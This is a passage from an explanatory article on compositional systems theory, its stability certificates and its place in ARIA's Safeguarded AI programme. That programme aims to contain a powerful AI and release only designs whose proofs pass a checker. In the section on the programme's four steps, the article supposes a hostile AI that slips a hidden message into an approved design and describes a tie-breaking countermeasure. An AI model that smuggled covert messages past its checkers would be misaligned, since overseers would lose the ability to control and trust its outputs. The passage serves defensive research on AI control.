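where dφ/dt is the rate at which φ(s) changes as the system moves. The function λ is the slack. It says how much of the decay of φ the certificate gives up. What remains, r − λ(r), must be zero at r = 0, strictly increasing and unbounded. Then φ falls whenever it is large compared with the input. By a theorem of the control theorist Eduardo Sontag, this makes the equilibrium locally input-to-state stable. Small inputs can push the system only a little way from rest, and it returns when they stop.

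A wiring has a slack κ as well, and its certificate requires

α₂(a) + κ(γ₁(o)) ≥ α₁(w♯(o, a))

γ₁(o) ≥ γ₂(w(o))

When systems compose, their storage functions add up and so do their slacks. COMP still produces a certificate, but it proves stability only if enough decay remains after subtracting the total slack. The assumption at the outer interface must also depend on the input alone.

Consider two systems in series. System 1 receives a and outputs m, which system 2 receives. From here on, the subscripts refer to the two systems. The assumptions of the parts add up to α₁(a) + α₂(m) and their guarantees to γ₁(m) + γ₂(o), while the whole has the assumption α₁(a). The wiring therefore has to satisfy

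α₁(a) + κ(γ₁(m) + γ₂(o)) ≥ α₁(a) + α₂(m)

Since κ is increasing, it is enough that κ(γ₁(m)) ≥ α₂(m). (Capucci and Myers print α₁ in this condition, but m has to meet the assumption α₂.) The total slack is λ₁ + λ₂ + κ, so stability follows if r − λ₁(r) − λ₂(r) − κ(r) is still strictly increasing and unbounded.

To see the check at work, take these two equations (the author's own example), where c is a constant:

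dx/dt = −x + a, dy/dt = −y + cx

With φ₁ = x², the rate of change is −2x² + 2xa, which is at most −x² + a². With φ₂ = y², it is at most −y² + c²x². Both parts are therefore certified without slack, with α₁(a) = a², γ₁(x) = x² and α₂(x) = c²x². The wiring requires κ(r) = c²r, which leaves r − c²r, so the check succeeds if c is between −1 and 1. For c = 2 the check fails, although the system is still stable. It succeeds if the second storage function is y²/8 instead, because the wiring then requires only κ(r) = r/2. A failed check may therefore be due only to the choice of storage functions.

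SUBST also carries over, provided that each map between systems sends no state except the equilibrium to the equilibrium.

This version falls outside the general construction, so Capucci and Myers build it by hand. The usual way of ordering pairs of numbers does not work because a larger storage function need not have a larger rate of change. The ordering they use instead does not fit the general definition of a certificate, which also has no place for slack. Both proof rules still hold.

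### Beyond state safety

The general construction covers only safety conditions on states. It cannot express the requirement that power eventually returns after every outage, because no single state violates it. Capucci and Myers hope to cover such properties by coupling the system to an automaton that tracks whether the requirement is being met, then finding a Lyapunov-type certificate for the pair. Their paper contains no implementation. The rules check certificates but don't find them, so a person or program has to supply φ, α and γ.

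Other researchers connected with Topos Institute are working on richer logics for certificates, starting from hyperdoctrines. A hyperdoctrine assigns to each list of typed variables the statements one can make about them, ordered by implication, and specifies how to substitute one expression for another. In *Free PLTL algebras and a coalgebraic extension of hyperdoctrines*, Le (2025) describes joint work with José Siqueira on adding linear temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually". Siqueira's *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines* translates hyperdoctrines for regular logic into the language of double categories. Regular logic has "and", "there exists" and equality, but not "or", "not" or "for all".

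*Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, an August 2026 seminar talk by Nachmany, uses regular logic to build a systems theory whose systems are logical formulas. A map from Moore machines to this theory would attach certificates to the machines. For example, the logic can express whether a machine has a state that its update leaves unchanged. Nachmany lists three future tasks: extending the method to stronger logics, explaining what a map from another systems theory into this one does, and working out examples to show that a certificate holds formally exactly when the machine has the corresponding property. In November 2026, Topos Institute advertised a postdoctoral position in Berkeley on compositional specifications.

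## What role does it have in Safeguarded AI, and what software exists?

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He wanted to make use of AI systems that are too dangerous to release but not too clever to contain. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, compares the plan to keeping a powerful genie in a mathematical box. It has four steps:

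1. People write a world model and a specification, with help from AI.
2. A contained AI produces a design, such as a small neural network that controls a power grid, together with a certificate.
3. A checker tests whether the certificate proves that the design, composed with the world model, meets the specification.
4. If the proof is correct, the design leaves the container and goes into use.

Nobody has to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But if many designs meet the specification, a hostile AI can choose one that carries a hidden message. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple proposes adding perhaps 50 tie-breaking criteria so that only one design is best and the AI has to prove it has found that design. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5 to 12 percent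 of GDP.

### What the theory had to supply

The theory strand, TA1.1, was to define the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Other teams would implement these languages, build a user interface, train AI systems to use the languages and apply the results. Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Programme Discussion Report* that existing languages for simulating engineered systems, such as Modelica, cannot adequately express probabilistic models or track their versions, let alone express proofs about neural controllers. He hoped that category theory would do for modelling what relational algebra did for databases in 1970.

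His report covers a two-day meeting in Birmingham in March 2024. The participants were coming to agree that systems should form one double category and specifications another, and that both should have their meanings in something like spans. The meaning of a system is the set P of its behaviours, with one function giving each behaviour's inputs and another giving its outputs. The meaning of a specification is a similar set Q of acceptable behaviours. A certificate stands for a function from P to Q that leaves the inputs and outputs unchanged. If such a function exists, everything the system does is acceptable.

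For example, the requirement might be that power must return after every outage (the author's own illustration). Each element of Q would then be a record of the grid's inputs and outputs, with a return time for each outage in the record. A function from P to Q would have to supply a return time for every outage that can occur in the model. The assume-guarantee certificates that Capucci and Myers worked out two years later check one step at a time instead of whole behaviours.

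The participants in Birmingham also wanted to reason about the probability of reaching a bad state when they know only bounds on it, so they considered spans whose elements carry weights.

ARIA later funded 22 TA1.1 projects. Myers leads the one on double categorical systems theory at Topos Research UK, with Owen Lynch, Libkind, Spivak and James Fairbanks of the University of Florida. According to ARIA, the team is meant to help experts and software work together to write an auditable model of the environment in which an AI system will operate. It is also meant to add formal verification, study when one model can replace another in systems that mix discrete and continuous change, and develop data formats for storing models. Capucci received a separate grant for a logic of specifications based on the same theory.

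The 22 projects were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages. *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025), a talk by another grant holder, places DOTS at the centre of the programme's approach.

### The programme changes course

ARIA originally planned to make a single £18 million award to a non-profit organisation for machine learning, the area it called TA2. In November 2025 it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He thought he would probably have rejected every applicant.

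ARIA decided instead to broaden the TA1 toolkit, which had been intended for controlling physical systems, to also cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their signals over the internet.

Meanwhile, the theory work became narrower. Myers had been responsible for integrating the formalisms of all the teams, which Baez considered a huge job. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog, Baez reports that all but a few teams had left the main project and could now work on whatever they liked. Three parts remained:

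- a "categorical core", which is software for programming with the concepts of category theory
- DOTS
- example applications, including coloured Petri nets

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page thesis on the whole setup by September 2026. Baez was an outside observer and apologised for any errors in his account. Teams that left the main project did not necessarily lose their grants, since ARIA still listed 15 of the 22 projects as active in August 2026, including Myers's.

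Dalrymple announced his departure in April 2026, and Nora Ammann took over. In the new programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann also attributes the change of course to countries having become less likely to agree soon on a checking procedure for powerful AI. She moved the £18 million to TA1 and renumbered the technical areas. "TA2" now means applications, previously TA3, but in documents from before the renumbering it means machine learning.

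Ammann wants TA1.1 to find a "meta-ontology", a common foundation in which people can express, combine and refine many modelling languages. It should allow any state space that countably many compact pieces can cover, as the intervals from −n to n cover the real line. It should also handle uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. She bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" and includes the Capucci and Myers paper in her reading list, but she does not name DOTS. DOTS is an obvious candidate, since its modules already cover many kinds of system. However, Ammann wants to combine languages, and DOTS still lacks a general theorem for coupling systems from different doctrines.

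In the mid-2026 interview, Dalrymple still expected the thesis by Myers and colleagues to come out in September. No published version had turned up by early December, though one may exist.

### Software

No software available in 2026 appears to implement all of DOTS. Dalrymple says in the interview that the programme's world modelling was "all theory" for the time being, although people had started implementing it. Existing software uses related mathematics.

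The oldest software is AlgebraicJulia, a family of packages for the programming language Julia. *Composing open dynamical systems I* (Lynch, 2023) gives the example of an ecologist who studies a hundred species. The ecologist thinks about interactions between pairs of species, but has to enter a differential equation with 100 variables, which no longer shows the separate interactions. With the packages Catlab and AlgebraicDynamics, the ecologist can instead supply a wiring diagram and a small equation for each interaction. The software then derives the joint equation and simulates it.

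AlgebraicDynamics implements the earlier operadic theory, on which Libkind and Myers later built DOTS. Libkind, Baas, Patterson and Fairbanks (2022) present this theory in *Operadic modeling of dynamical systems*. They show that Euler's method respects composition for systems including those that share variables, so a program can discretise each interaction separately. The operadic theory has no maps between systems with different interfaces, so it cannot carry certificates from parts to wholes the way DOTS does. Topos Institute's *Operadic systems engineering* describes a project with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University to adapt AlgebraicJulia for project management.

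CatColab, also from Topos Institute, is a web application in which several people can build and analyse a model together. It uses a double category, called a double theory, to describe a modelling language, whereas DOTS uses double categories to describe how systems connect and compare. *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories* (Patterson, 2026) explains that each type of object in the theory specifies a category in the model. Each type of arrow specifies a profunctor, which is a collection of arrows from the objects of one category to the objects of another.

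This makes it possible to reuse code. Biologists draw networks of genes that promote or inhibit one another, and analysts of economic or social systems draw causal loop diagrams, in which quantities raise or lower one another. In both, two negative links in a row amount to a positive one. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) points out that one back end serves both because the mathematics is the same.

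Differential equations fit this design less well. Patterson argues that it is not useful to treat systems of such equations, or stock-flow diagrams, as categories, and he proposes extending CatColab to models made of plain sets. *CatColab v0.4* (Topos Institute, 2026) describes a release that added "compositional notebooks" and new analyses of Petri nets. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) presents work to connect CatColab to Decapodes, a program for composing and solving partial differential equations. *ACT for modeling* says that developers are also implementing ideas from DOTS in CatColab, so the two may converge.

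Baez named Amar Hadzihasanovic and Lynch among the likely builders of the categorical core. Hadzihasanovic has since released alifib, an experimental proof assistant that runs in a browser, which he describes in the programme's notebook, published by ARIA (2026). For example, a user might enter the rule that "ab" may become "ba" and start with the word "abab". The program lists every place where the rule applies, and applying it three times gives "bbaa". The record of these steps is a diagram that the user can inspect and use in other proofs. AI agents can also propose steps, and a small trusted kernel checks every step.

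The theory behind alifib is higher-dimensional rewriting, not DOTS, and Hadzihasanovic does not call it the categorical core. Another program, Kolm, is a database that checks proofs while many contributors are still building them. Dalrymple says it will be Safeguarded AI's proof assistant and exchange results with Lean, an established one, but Kolm is at a very early stage.

### World models built so far

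The programme's most detailed published models are stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs). In an SDCPN, transitions use up and produce tokens, and each token carries data, called its colour. The data can change continuously according to a differential equation, with or without random noise. Transitions fire after random delays, and guards can block them until the data meet some condition. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these nets at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. The company HASH, which leads the programme's work on user interfaces, has built Petrinaut, an open-source editor and simulator for SDCPNs.

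One of HASH's examples is a supplier who refills a customer's nitrogen tank. In the simplest version, the tank starts with 42 units and the supplier sends more whenever the customer has drawn another 8. But nitrogen also boils off, and if enough is lost, the tank is empty before the customer has drawn another 8 units, so no order goes out and the production line stops forever. A program can find this deadlock by listing every state the net can reach, and the same method can prove that a net never reaches a given bad state. It only works if there are finitely many states.

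The larger examples do not satisfy this condition. One has eight trucks, each a token with 19 data fields, including brake, engine and tyre wear. Another follows batches of silicon wafers through 28 production steps in 16 machine chambers. HASH has simulated both, but describes formal guarantees for such models as an open research problem.

Jade Master's group has £279,000 from ARIA to work on this problem, according to its Manifund funding request, *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*. Petrinaut already uses the group's first method for checking models, which relies on random sampling. Sampling can show that failures are rare, but not that they are impossible. The group is now developing a logic for statements about time, as well as compositionality theorems to limit the growth in the number of states. It expects the programme to end in November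 2027.

HASH does not mention DOTS in its account of these models, and DOTS could not yet fully describe the larger ones. For example, road conditions in the truck model follow a stochastic differential equation, which the clocks of Lynch and colleagues do not cover.

### Can anyone trust the world model?

A proof about a world model holds in the real world only if the model is accurate. Interviewing Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz said he felt he was only moving his uncertainty from the AI to the model. Dalrymple replied that the model only has to support proofs of limited claims, such as that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent, rather than predict everything that will happen. He added that good scientific theories are short, unlike engineering designs, so many thousands of scientists could check the assumptions behind the proofs with help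 from AI, even if nobody could follow the proofs themselves.

This answer is more convincing for some parts of a model than for others. The rate at which heat leaks into a nitrogen tank follows from well-tested physics. But HASH's model also assumes that customers use gas at a constant rate, and its truck model assumes that all trucks are the same kind. Physics guarantees neither assumption, and a proof that relies on constant use may not hold if demand suddenly rises.

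Ammann proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the model and, in some applications, having a backup controller. This helps if the check detects the problem in time. Because the model is composed of parts, an engineer who finds out which part is wrong can often correct it and recertify only that part.

### Could it do harm?

Baez has stayed out of the programme, although his work on structured and decorated cospans helped inspire DOTS. In the comments on his post, he agrees that it is safer on average for category theorists to work on safeguards than on more powerful AI, but adds that they could also avoid AI altogether or choose applications likely to do good, as he does with software for epidemiology. He worries that such flexible mathematics can serve other purposes, and he does not want to avoid responsibility for the consequences.

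Capucci replied that category theorists work at such a high level of abstraction that they can never rule out harmful applications. In his view, withdrawing from applied work would waste the resources society has given them. He describes the programme as "next-gen control theory", which could, for instance, help balance electricity grids during the move to cleaner energy. He sees preventing misuse as a political task for everyone.

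Capucci gives good reasons to expect benefits, but he does not offer a way to limit the harm. A certificate shows that a system meets its specification, whether the system is a ventilator or a weapon. ARIA's tools could also lead more directly to the outcome that worries Baez, because ARIA intends to release them as open source and Dalrymple hopes that leading AI companies will use them to train models in formal reasoning. ARIA does fund separate work by social scientists on how to govern the results.

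### Is the theory needed?

Engineers can already verify ordinary software without DOTS. Ammann cites the seL4 operating system kernel, which is formally verified and withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken too much effort for large systems, but she expects AI tools to change that. If AI can do this with existing methods, a new theory of systems may seem unnecessary.

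Software is easier to verify, however, because the rules of the programming language already determine what a program does. Nobody has written down comparable rules for a power grid, where physics, control software, weather and customers all affect one another. Ammann wants to extend verification to such systems, which requires models with continuous states and uncertain probabilities. But her initial focus is cybersecurity, where existing methods work best, so early successes there may provide little evidence about DOTS.

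SDCPNs are a harder challenge to the theory. HASH points out that they are as expressive as general stochastic hybrid systems, which can represent almost any combination of physical processes and digital control. A modeller could therefore write everything in this one language and leave the proofs to AI. Ammann objects that committing to a single language limits what the programme can model later. The growth in the number of states is a more immediate problem, and is why Master's group wants compositionality theorems. Large SDCPNs will probably need a theory of composition, but it could be designed for these nets alone.
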